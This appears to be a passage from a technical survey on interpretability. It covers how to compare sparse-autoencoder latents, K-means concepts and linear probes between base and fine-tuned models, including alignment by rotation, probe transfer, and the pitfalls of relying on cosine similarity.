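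The component that all activations share has a larger effect. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) studied five families of language models and found that the average cosine between random activations exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed the average activation of each token in the vocabulary. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, the distance from these averages to their common centre was typically 0.6 to 0.7 times the centre's distance from zero. With a ratio of 0.65, the formula for a shared component gives unrelated tokens a cosine of about $1/(1 + 0.65^2) = 0.70$.

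Activations for closely related inputs can be even more similar. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.90 between layer-17 activations for 169 demographic groups. Concepts extracted from a single word are a similarly narrow set.

If unrelated concepts have a cosine of $c_0$ and their specific parts are spread over $d_e$ dimensions, the best match by chance is roughly

$$c_0 + (1 - c_0)\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln K}{d_e}}$$

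With $c_0 = 0.85$ and $d_e = 940$, the floor for K-means concepts is 0.86 for 20 concepts and 0.87 for 131,072. The shared component therefore largely determines the floor, and the number of concepts, $K$, has little effect.

SAE decoder vectors have a smaller shared component, but they are not evenly spread either. EleutherAI found an average cosine of 0.33 for pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed, which is twice the chance limit of 0.16. This doesn't mean that chance often produces matches at 0.7. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, far fewer latents reappeared consistently across seeds than with the trained model.

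### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow concepts in a larger dictionary replace one broad concept in a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example found by Bricken and colleagues, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

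Suppose a small dictionary has one concept for "dog", while a larger one has "terrier", "retriever" and "poodle". Each breed vector is 0.9 times the dog direction plus 0.44 times a direction of its own, and all four directions are at right angles. Every breed then has a cosine of 0.90 with "dog" and 0.81 with each other breed. In practice, small differences between extractions would break the tie, so "retriever" might have the highest cosine with "dog" in one extraction, at 0.91, and "terrier" in the next. The highest cosine would stay the same, but the words and images decoded from the matched concept would change.

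The problem is worse if both dictionaries split the concept, but in different ways. Suppose the base dictionary divides dogs by breed and the fine-tuned one by place:

| | "dog on a beach" | "dog on a sofa" | "dog in a park" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrier" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "retriever" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "poodle" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Every cosine is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so every base concept passes a threshold of 0.7. All six one-to-one matchings have the same total cosine, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The high cosines show that both dictionaries have concepts about dogs, but not that fine-tuning turned "terrier" into "dog on a beach".

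Activation patterns can reveal a split that decoder vectors hide. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which a broad latent and its narrower replacements all have the same decoder vector. Each replacement is as strongly active as the original on its own share of the inputs and inactive elsewhere. The activation similarity between the original and replacement $i$ is then

$$\rho_i = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

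where $m$ is the energy of the original latent (its average squared activation) and $m_i$ is the part that replacement $i$ takes over. If three breeds account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the energy of "dog", the similarities are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. With three equal parts, each is 0.58. At a threshold of 0.7, decoder vectors would then give three perfect matches and activation patterns none.

In absorption, a narrow latent takes over some of a broad latent's inputs, and the broad latent stays active on the rest. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words starting with "L", which may be inactive on "lion" because a latent for that word also covers its first letter. Likewise, a "dog" latent might be active on every breed except poodles. If poodles made up 30% of the original "dog" latent's energy, the activation similarity between the two versions would be $\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84$, while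 their decoder cosine could still be 1. The "poodle" latent would now contain both a general dog part and a poodle part. If the two parts are equally long and at right angles, the latent's cosine with each part is 0.71, so it matches two latents equally well in a dictionary that keeps the parts separate.

Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a small SAE with three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, because it could then represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two. They found signs of such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. It had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance of the decoder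 vectors.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to test how similarity between concepts affects reproducibility. They created 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread through the space and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane they covered was much more reproducible. In such a case, comparing the planes would be more informative than comparing individual vectors. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

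### Does the match rate fall as $K$ grows?

Khayatan and colleagues varied $K$ from 5 to 60 in their shift-vector test. The average and highest word overlap between matched concepts changed little in all three fine-tunings, with or without the shift.

In Paulo and Belrose's seed study, by contrast, larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, EleutherAI found that the encoder and decoder gave different matches for more than 30% of the latents, even with no minimum cosine. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

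These findings are compatible because they come from different measures and very different ranges of concept counts. Even 60 concepts for a single word are few compared with the tens of thousands in an SAE. Word overlap is also less sensitive than a cosine threshold, since many words fit every concept for "dog". And average overlap can stay level while individual concepts are matched to different ones. The sweep by Khayatan and colleagues suggests that their recovery result doesn't depend on choosing $K = 20$, but it doesn't show that individual matches are reliable.

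The fraction of shared latents also gives only half the picture. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained SAEs of different sizes on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns texts into vectors, and repeated three sizes with another seed. At a cosine of at least 0.7, it found:

| Latents | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
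| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

From the smallest to the largest of these three SAEs, the fraction of concepts matched across seeds fell from 92% to 54%, but the number matched rose 38-fold. Part of the fall in the fraction may be because the largest SAE also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents also reduces overlap.

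Match rates don't always fall as SAEs get larger. Gerasimov and colleagues counted a latent as stable if it had a match at 0.7 or above in at least 95% of the other runs. They compared SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents at nine combinations of model and layer. The stable fraction was lower in the larger SAEs in seven cases and higher in two. In Pythia-160M, going from the smaller SAE to the larger one raised it from 42% to 63% in layer 4 but lowered it from 51% to 32% in layer 7. A match rate measured at one size and layer therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate at another.

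It is also unclear why larger SAEs often share a smaller fraction of their latents. EleutherAI suggested splitting and absorption as causes, since two SAEs can absorb different concepts and still reconstruct the activations equally well. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption isn't the main cause, partly because it becomes more common with longer training, which made their SAEs more similar. Rare concepts are probably part of the explanation, because a larger SAE has room for more of them and each has fewer training examples than a common concept. In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words.

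### Dictionaries of different sizes

Matching a small dictionary to a larger one shows which concepts remain when there is room for more detail. In the Gemini results, 48% of the latents in the 32,768-latent SAE had matches in both larger SAEs, and 54% had matches in a second SAE of the same size. Most of the unmatched latents would therefore probably have lacked a match even without a change in size. The gap is much wider for the smallest SAE, with 512 latents, where 59% had matches in every larger SAE and 92% had matches in a second SAE of the same size. Its directions are reproducible, but many seem too coarse to appear in every larger SAE.

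*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* explains such coarse directions as mixtures of concepts that larger SAEs separate. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent SAE covered mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise.

A broad concept that splits as $K$ grows can also return at a larger $K$. In the paper, the best latent for detecting words starting with "a" became worse as the SAEs grew, because latents for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" took over many of the words, but it improved again in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many active latents as the largest. The prefix latents also became more distinct, with their median cosine falling from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. A large $K$ therefore doesn't always produce near-duplicates. K-means can't recover a broad concept this way, because a cluster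 for all dogs can't exist alongside one for poodles.

Matching in the other direction, from the larger dictionary to the smaller, helps find concepts that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. The larger SAE had a latent for "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of about 0.3 with it, well above the chance limit of 0.13, but those latents represented different concepts. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

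They also tested latents by adding them to the smaller SAE one at a time. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds something new, while one that worsens it probably duplicates something already there. In GPT-2, latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so they used 0.7 as the threshold between new latents and duplicates. For two SAEs from Gemma 2, they chose 0.4. To handle splits, they linked every pair above the threshold and treated each connected group as a unit. In the dog example, "dog" would form one group with all three breeds, so they wouldn't have to choose one breed as its match.

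If the base model's dictionary has 20 concepts and the fine-tuned model's has 40, a base concept may split into several because the second dictionary is larger rather than because of fine-tuning. Extracting 40 concepts from the base model as well would show whether the same split appears there.

Two dictionaries of the same size can still differ in how finely they divide a topic. For example, if fine-tuning makes differences between places more prominent, K-means may use more of its 20 clusters for places and merge some dog breeds, even if the model still distinguishes them. If "poodle" has no partner at $K = 20$ but gets a close one when the fine-tuned dictionary grows to 40, the concept was probably merged with others rather than lost.

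### Choosing and reporting $K$

No single $K$ is correct for every comparison. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. With K-means, the number of images also limits the choice. Suppose that, after centring, each activation has a part of length 3 for its concept and a part of length 10 particular to the image, all at right angles. With $n$ images in each cluster, two centroids for the same concept from separate sets of images have a cosine of

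$$\frac{9}{9 + 100/n}$$

The ceiling is 0.90 with 100 images per cluster, but only 0.69 with 25. Quadrupling $K$ could therefore lower it considerably, even if the concepts were just as distinct.

A sensible sweep uses at least three values of $K$, such as 10, 20 and 40. At each value, it repeats the extraction with several seeds in both models and measures the floor and ceiling again. A report should give match rates beside mean cosines, because a mean doesn't show how many concepts lack a close match. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) matched small SAEs to larger ones and reported one case where the mean best cosine was about 0.90, but only 55% to 65% of latents had a match above 0.9.

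*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) is a useful model for reporting because it gives the mean best cosine, the fraction of latents with a cosine above 0.7, and the fraction that also meet the stricter encoder and decoder test. Such fractions also depend on which latents are included in the denominator. Some studies exclude latents that have effectively stopped working, while *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* counts them as unmatched.

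This invented sweep shows how to read the results. "Matched" is the percentage of base concepts whose partner passes the chosen threshold:

| $K$ | Base and fine-tuned: mean cosine | Base and fine-tuned: matched | Two base extractions: mean cosine | Two base extractions: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 80% | 0.97 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 65% | 0.96 | 90% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 45% | 0.94 | 70% |

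Between the base and fine-tuned models, the match rate falls from 80% to 45% as $K$ grows. It falls almost as much between two extractions from the base model, so most of the decline comes from increasing $K$. The gap between the two rates stays at 20 to 25 percentage points, which is better evidence that fine-tuning has an effect. A gap that appeared only at $K = 40$ could reflect how the extractions happened to divide a few broad concepts.

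## When a concept survives but its cosine falls

Fine-tuning can lower a concept's cosine without changing the concept, because it can move the whole activation space at once. Take the activations of the base model and group their coordinates into pairs. Then turn every pair by 60 degrees, so that a pair $(x, y)$ becomes

$$(0.5x - 0.87y,\;\; 0.87x + 0.5y)$$

The dot product of the old pair with the new one is $0.5(x^2 + y^2)$, because the other terms cancel. Adding these up over all the pairs gives half the vector's squared length, and turning doesn't change the length, so every concept's old and new vectors have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The angle between any two concepts in the same version stays the same, because both vectors turn together. If the later layers' weights change to match, the model's output doesn't change either.

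With a threshold of 0.7, every concept in this example would count as lost. Matching can also pair a concept with the wrong partner. Suppose "street" is $(1, 0)$ in one pair of coordinates, "road" is $(0.5, 0.87)$, and both are zero elsewhere. After the turn, "street" lands where "road" was. The base "road" then has a cosine of 1 with the fine-tuned "street" and only 0.5 with the fine-tuned "road", so it is matched to "street".

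Rotation is only one of the changes that can leave a model's behaviour intact. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give the same output scores on every input, an invertible affine map relates their final-layer activations:

$$h' = Ah + b$$

The proof assumes that both models have the same number of dimensions, that the activations span all of them, and that the output matrices have full rank. The matrix $A$ can rotate, stretch or skew the space, and $b$ shifts it. Identical behaviour therefore guarantees nothing about the cosines between the two versions. These changes affect a comparison differently:

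| Change to all activations | Cosine of a concept with its later self | Geometry within the version | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Can fall to any value | Unchanged | Orthogonal map |
| Adding the same vector | Can fall for K-means centroids, but needn't for SAE decoder vectors | Distances unchanged, angles measured from zero change | Centring |
| Multiplying all coordinates by the same positive number | Unchanged | Angles unchanged | None needed |
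| Multiplying coordinates by different positive numbers | Usually falls | Changes | General linear map |

For example, adding $(-6, 0)$ to the centroid $(3, 4)$ gives $(-3, 4)$, which has a cosine of 0.28 with the original. An SAE can absorb such a shift in its fixed vector $b$. Stretching some coordinates more than others, unlike a shift, changes the distances between concepts. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, but multiplying their first coordinates by 10 raises their cosine to 0.98. No information is lost, because dividing the first coordinates by 10 restores the original vectors.

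### Transferring a probe

A probe offers a way to check whether a concept is still present when its cosine is low. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, used this test on DINOv3-Base, an image model, before and after fine-tuning to recognise individual western lowland gorillas. The fine-tuning used labels for the gorillas' identities but not for their sex or age. The researchers then trained probes for both on each layer's activations. The test works like this:

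1. Train one probe on the base model's activations and another on the fine-tuned model's activations, using the same labelled inputs.
2. Test each probe on its own version with held-out inputs. Here, these were photographs of gorillas that neither the probes nor the fine-tuning had used.
3. Apply the base probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's activations for the held-out inputs. Do the same in the other direction.
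4. Compare each transferred probe with the probe trained on that version.

If the transferred probe does about as well, the old direction still separates the classes, even if the cosine between the probes is low. If it does badly but the fine-tuned model's own probe does well, the information has survived but is no longer readable in the same way. If the fine-tuned model's own probe also fails, the information may be gone or no longer linearly readable.

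The fine-tuned model's probes reached AUCs of up to 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. The base model's probes did similarly well, so fine-tuning hadn't created these concepts. But the cosine similarity between the two models' sex probes fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Probes still transferred well between the models in most layers, though less well near the output. In the middle layers, age probes also transferred better in one direction than the other.

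The results suggest that the concepts survived throughout, but that fine-tuning changed how the last layers represent them. In the middle layers, the old probes still worked even though the cosine fell, so the cosine there is a poor guide to whether a concept survived.

Some of the fall may come from the probes rather than from a change in the model. Only 46 gorillas in the training set had a label for sex, and the probes separated the training images perfectly. Many directions in a 768-dimensional space can do that, so two probes trained on different gorillas might have a low cosine even within one version of the model. That cosine would be the highest to expect between versions, and without it the size of the real change is uncertain. Still, the last-layer cosine of 0.25 is about seven times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two probes in that layer are probably related.

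Nolting and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model uses the sex direction. They added it to the activations for a photograph and checked which other gorillas the model then rated most similar. The match changed from the same sex to the opposite sex for 24% of photographs, compared with less than 4% for random directions. Repeating the experiment with the base model's direction would show whether that direction still has this effect, which a probe can't show.

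### Why a probe can work at a low cosine

A probe scores an activation by projecting it onto the probe's weight vector, so if the activations hardly vary along some direction, the probe's weights in that direction barely affect its scores. Those weights still count fully in the cosine. For example, the probes $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have a cosine of −0.8, but they give almost identical scores if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second.

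Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, test a cosine that takes this into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w, w') = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w'}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\,\sqrt{w'^\top \Sigma\, w'}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For the two probes above, the weighted cosine is 0.998. The researchers trained probes on different datasets and tried to predict how well each would work on another dataset. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUC in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% in one. In an extreme case from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truthfulness probes had ordinary cosines near zero for most pairs of domains, including a pair where transfer reached an AUC of 0.99.

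These studies changed the data rather than the model, but the same reasoning applies to two versions of a model. The weighting suits vectors that read activations, such as probes and SAE encoder vectors, but is less clearly right for centroids and decoder vectors. Even for probes, it worked less well when the probe's weight vector was the difference between two class means.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured both the angle and the transfer in language models. The study trained probes on four base models to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. It then applied the probes unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning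 model.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. To see what to expect, let $s$ be the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the spread within each class. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

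where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the class difference turns by an angle $\theta$ and the spread is the same in all directions, an unchanged probe keeps $s\cos\theta$. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 would then fall to 0.92 at 30 degrees and 0.79 at 60 degrees. At a cosine of 0.25, as in the last layer of the gorilla study, it would fall to 0.66. Small angles therefore cost little, while the uniform 60-degree turn would do visible damage to a probe even though no concept had changed.

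On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probes don't read, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only four models.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, and it rotated the prompt-length direction more. Similar rotation across unrelated concepts suggests a broad shift in the activation space rather than a change in one concept. The same check can be used when comparing dictionaries. If nearly all cosines have fallen to about 0.8, a cosine of 0.8 for one concept is not evidence that this concept in particular changed.

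Good transfer isn't guaranteed, as many of the frozen probes in Duan's study got noticeably worse after LoRA fine-tuning.

### Did fine-tuning CLIP remove its concepts?

CLIP is a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on the original image vectors and applied it to a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The SAE had 2,048 latents, of which 16 were active on each image. They also tried a fine-tuning method that penalises any change to the image vectors:

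| Version | Variance unexplained by the original SAE | Latent overlap with the original | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on change | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

An unexplained variance above 1 means that the SAE reconstructed the vectors worse than always predicting their mean would have. The measurements don't support Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that standard fine-tuning "erases" about 80% of semantic concepts.

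Latent overlap is the number of latents active in both versions on an image, divided by the number active overall, averaged over images. If "overall" means active in at least one version, an overlap of 0.19 means that about five of each version's 16 active latents are shared. Both versions are analysed with the same SAE, which was trained only on the original model. If fine-tuning rotated the activation space, the SAE would often activate the wrong latents, and the overlap would fall even if every concept survived. Overlap also fell to 0.67 in the version with the penalty, whose geometry had hardly changed, so some of the drop may come from small changes in which latents are among the 16 most active.

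A shift alone could also explain the high unexplained variance. Adding the same vector to every activation increases the reconstruction error if the SAE can't represent that vector, but it doesn't change the variance around the mean. A shift slightly longer than the typical distance of an activation from the mean would be enough to raise the unexplained variance from 0.22 to 1.28.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which images each version treats as similar. Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling don't affect it, so a value of 0.40 means that fine-tuning did more than make these simple changes. But stretching some directions more than others can lower CKA just as far without losing information. For six uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, multiplying one of them by 10 reduces CKA to 0.43.

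The best evidence on whether the concepts survived is a classification test elsewhere in the paper. CLIP can classify images by comparing their vectors with text vectors for the class names. The text vectors came from the original model, so using them with the fine-tuned image encoder is another transfer test. Average accuracy on four sets of everyday images fell only from 86.7% to 83.1%, which would hardly be possible if fine-tuning had removed or completely moved 80% of the relevant concepts. However, the accuracy figures come from an earlier paper's fine-tuned model, which may not be the one analysed with the SAE, and the test provides little evidence about concepts that aren't needed to classify these images.

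Much of the original information probably survived standard fine-tuning in a form that the old SAE couldn't detect. One could test this directly by training a linear model to predict each original latent's activation from the fine-tuned vectors, then checking it on held-out images. Latents that remain predictable have moved, while the others may be lost. SAEs trained on base language models often work better on fine-tuned versions, so the failure in CLIP isn't inevitable.

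### Aligning the two spaces before matching

If the whole space has moved, the remedy is to estimate the movement and undo it before matching. Run both versions on the same inputs and subtract each version's mean. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the resulting base and fine-tuned activations, with one row per input. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings the rows of $X$ closest to those of $Y$:

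$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|XQ - Y\|^2$$

Since $Q$ doesn't change lengths, this is the same as making $\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y)$ as large as possible. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) gives the standard solution. Write the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ as $LDR^\top$, where $L$ and $R$ are orthogonal and $D$ contains the singular values. Then

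$$Q = LR^\top$$

SAE concepts can be matched by multiplying each base decoder vector by $Q$ and comparing the result with the fine-tuned decoder vectors. For K-means, the base mean is subtracted from each base centroid before multiplying by $Q$, and the result is compared with the centred fine-tuned centroids. In the example with the 60-degree turn, this raises the cosine between each concept's base and fine-tuned vectors from 0.5 to 1.

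A general linear map $P$, fitted by least squares, can also undo unequal stretching. It requires more care:

- **Encoder vectors.** A linear map moves encoder and decoder vectors differently. If the first coordinate of every activation doubles, the decoder vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 1)$, but the encoder vector $(1, 1)$ must become $(0.5, 1)$ to give the same scores. With a rotation, both kinds of vector move in the same way.
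- **Shrinking.** Least squares shrinks what it can't predict. If the fine-tuned model has lost a concept, the map may reduce its vector to almost nothing, and the cosine ignores length. A report should therefore give the length of each mapped vector as well as its cosine.

The more flexible map can be worse for matching. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately on different languages by searching one model's activations for the translation of a sentence given to the other. The nearest activation was the right one in 0.2% of cases without a map and 88.7% after a Procrustes rotation. An affine map gave a smaller average error but found the right counterpart less often, probably because it distorted the angles. Procrustes is a sensible default for two versions of one model, and the linear map can be used to check for stretching.

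### How an alignment can overfit

Fitting the rotation to the concept pairs themselves makes the result meaningless. In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters, while matching 20 pairs of vectors imposes at most 81,920 constraints. If the 20 concepts within each model are at right angles to one another, some rotation takes every base concept exactly to its partner, even when the pairs are random.

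Real concepts aren't exactly at right angles, but this makes little difference. For two sets of 20 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the mean cosine after fitting is about 0.999. A common component doesn't prevent the problem either, because the fit is perfect whenever the pairwise cosines within one set match those within the other. Cosines this high would look like excellent evidence that every concept had survived, even if the two sets were unrelated.

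The map should therefore be fitted to activations, which are much more numerous. Even then it can overfit. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, show that Procrustes makes two sets of activations look more similar than they are when there are many dimensions and few inputs. If two unrelated sets are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions and the number of inputs $n$ is much larger than $d$, their apparent similarity after fitting is about

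$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, this value is 0.27 with 41,000 inputs and 0.09 with 410,000. Halving it takes four times as many inputs. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so a million tokens from a few documents reduce it much less than a million independent inputs would.

Held-out inputs reveal the overfitting, since a map between unrelated activations won't work on new ones. A reliable procedure is:

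1. Split the inputs into two groups, keeping all the tokens of a document together.
2. Compute the means and fit the map on one group.
3. Apply both to the other group, and measure how close the mapped base activations are to the fine-tuned ones.
4. Repeat the fit with the inputs of one version shuffled. On held-out inputs, the similarity should fall to about zero.
5. If the real map passes, freeze it, apply it to the concept vectors and match them.

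This map is fitted without using the concepts and moves all of them together, so it is a stricter test than the shift vectors of Khayatan and colleagues, which move each concept separately.

Activations on the chosen inputs may hardly vary along some directions, which leaves the rotation undetermined there. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which aligns activations for different languages, found that such directions carried at most 1.7% of a held-out activation. Choosing the best-fitting rotation that was closest to no rotation hardly changed its results. That choice makes particular sense for fine-tuning, since both versions started with the same coordinates.

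Alignment isn't always necessary. Tsatsos found that when models were trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, the average cosine between their activations and those of the originals was at least 0.9998. Anyone who does use a map should report the cosines before and after applying it. If a concept's cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the concept has moved with the rest of the space. If it stays at 0.5, either the concept has changed relative to the others or the difference comes from the extraction.

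### Do linear maps carry individual concepts?

Linear maps can carry concept vectors even between models that don't share a base. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, took steering vectors for 11 concepts, such as happiness and fairness, from three chat models. They fitted linear maps to the models' activations on shared texts, then used the mapped vectors to steer the other models. They report that the mapped vectors failed to beat no steering in only 4 of 216 cases. Their main table has 10 failures in 108 comparisons, which is still a high success rate. Vectors transferred with no map or a random one usually failed.

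As a held-out test, they also fitted maps on texts about one concept and used them to carry the vector for another. Their table shows 22 failures in 108 comparisons. The maps therefore capture a relationship that many concepts share, although they work better for the concepts they were fitted on.

An alignment that works well on average can still fail for a particular concept. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. Probes carried over well, but steering vectors that change the language of a response worked for only some languages. They also divided SAE latents into structural ones, such as a latent for the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as a latent for food. Structural latents carried over fairly consistently, while semantic latents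 tended to carry over either well or badly. Because a good average fit on held-out activations doesn't show that a given concept survived, the concept itself has to be tested, for example by checking whether its mapped encoder vector is active on the same held-out inputs in the fine-tuned model as in the pretrained one.

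## When the cosine is high but the meaning has changed

Two latents can add the same direction and still represent different concepts. Suppose a latent in the base model activates on requests for weapons instructions and adds a vector that makes the model more likely to refuse. Its match in the fine-tuned model adds the same vector but activates on questions about medicines instead. The decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, yet a monitor that used the new latent to detect weapons requests would miss them.

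Whether two latents have the same meaning therefore depends on what you compare:

| Measure | What it compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | The directions that the latents add | Only the SAE weights |
| Activation similarity | The inputs on which they are active, and how strongly | Running the same inputs up to the chosen layer |
| Causal similarity | How the output changes when each latent is removed | Running the later layers again for each latent |

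Suvorikova and colleagues define all three as cosines. Decoder similarity is the ordinary cosine between the decoder vectors $d$ and $d'$. Activation similarity is the cosine between the latents' activation patterns. If $f$ and $f'$ are their activations on an input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f f']}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f'^2]}}$$

Activations can't be negative, so $\rho$ runs from 0, for latents that are never active together, to 1, for latents whose activations are always proportional.

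Causal similarity begins with an ablation, which removes a latent's contribution $f d$ from the activation $x$. The rest of the model, $F$, then turns the edited activation into an output, and the output changes by

$$e = F(x - f d) - F(x)$$

Causal similarity is the cosine between the changes $e$ and $e'$ that the two latents produce, taken over all inputs together.

### Same direction, different inputs

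In November 2026, Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder and activation similarity don't constrain each other at all. Either can be 0 while the other is 1, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly. Their proof uses two simple cases:

- **Decoder similarity 1, activation similarity 0.** Every activation is a positive multiple $z$ of one direction $g$, which could stand for praise. One latent is active only when $z$ is at most 2, and the other only when $z$ is above 2. Both add $g$, but one responds to mild praise and the other to strong praise, so they are never active together.
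- **Decoder similarity 0, activation similarity 1.** Every activation contains equal amounts of two directions at right angles. One latent adds the first direction and the other adds the second. They are always active together and equally strongly, but their decoder vectors have nothing in common.

Matching by decoder vectors would accept the first pair as perfect and reject the second.

Trained SAEs contain milder versions of the first case. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents from one SAE for Pythia-160M whose decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74. One is active on definite articles such as "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but both were active together only 7 times.

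The two directions nevertheless have much the same effect. Zhang and Wang added each one, scaled to the same length, in places where neither latent was naturally active. Both raised the model's score for the same chosen token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the cosine between their effects was 0.94. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding because the SAE has split one direction among latents that respond to different contexts.

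Among pairs of latents with closely aligned decoder vectors, they found that 21.5% were active in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly where the other was also active. Both latents in each pair came from the same SAE, so these figures don't measure the error rate for matches between a base and a fine-tuned model. But if the base dictionary contained the "the" latent and the fine-tuned one contained the "whose" latent, a threshold of 0.7 would match them as the same concept.

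A low cosine between the encoder vectors can indicate that the meaning has changed. The two determiner latents had an encoder cosine of only 0.21, so they would have failed EleutherAI's stricter test, which requires both the encoder and decoder cosines to reach 0.7.

### How the effect on the output depends on both

For small changes, the rest of the model is approximately linear. Its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into the resulting change in the output, so removing a latent changes the output by about $-f J d$. If $J$ is the same for every input, the average dot product of two latents' effects is

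$$\mathbb{E}[e \cdot e'] \approx \mathbb{E}[f f']\;(Jd \cdot Jd')$$

Dividing by the sizes of the effects gives the factorisation that Suvorikova and colleagues derive:

$$\text{causal similarity} \approx \rho \times \cos(Jd, Jd')$$

The first factor measures whether the latents are active on the same inputs, and the second is the cosine between their directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. Neither factor can exceed 1, so under these assumptions two latents with an activation similarity of 0.5 cannot have a causal similarity above 0.5, even if their decoder vectors are identical.

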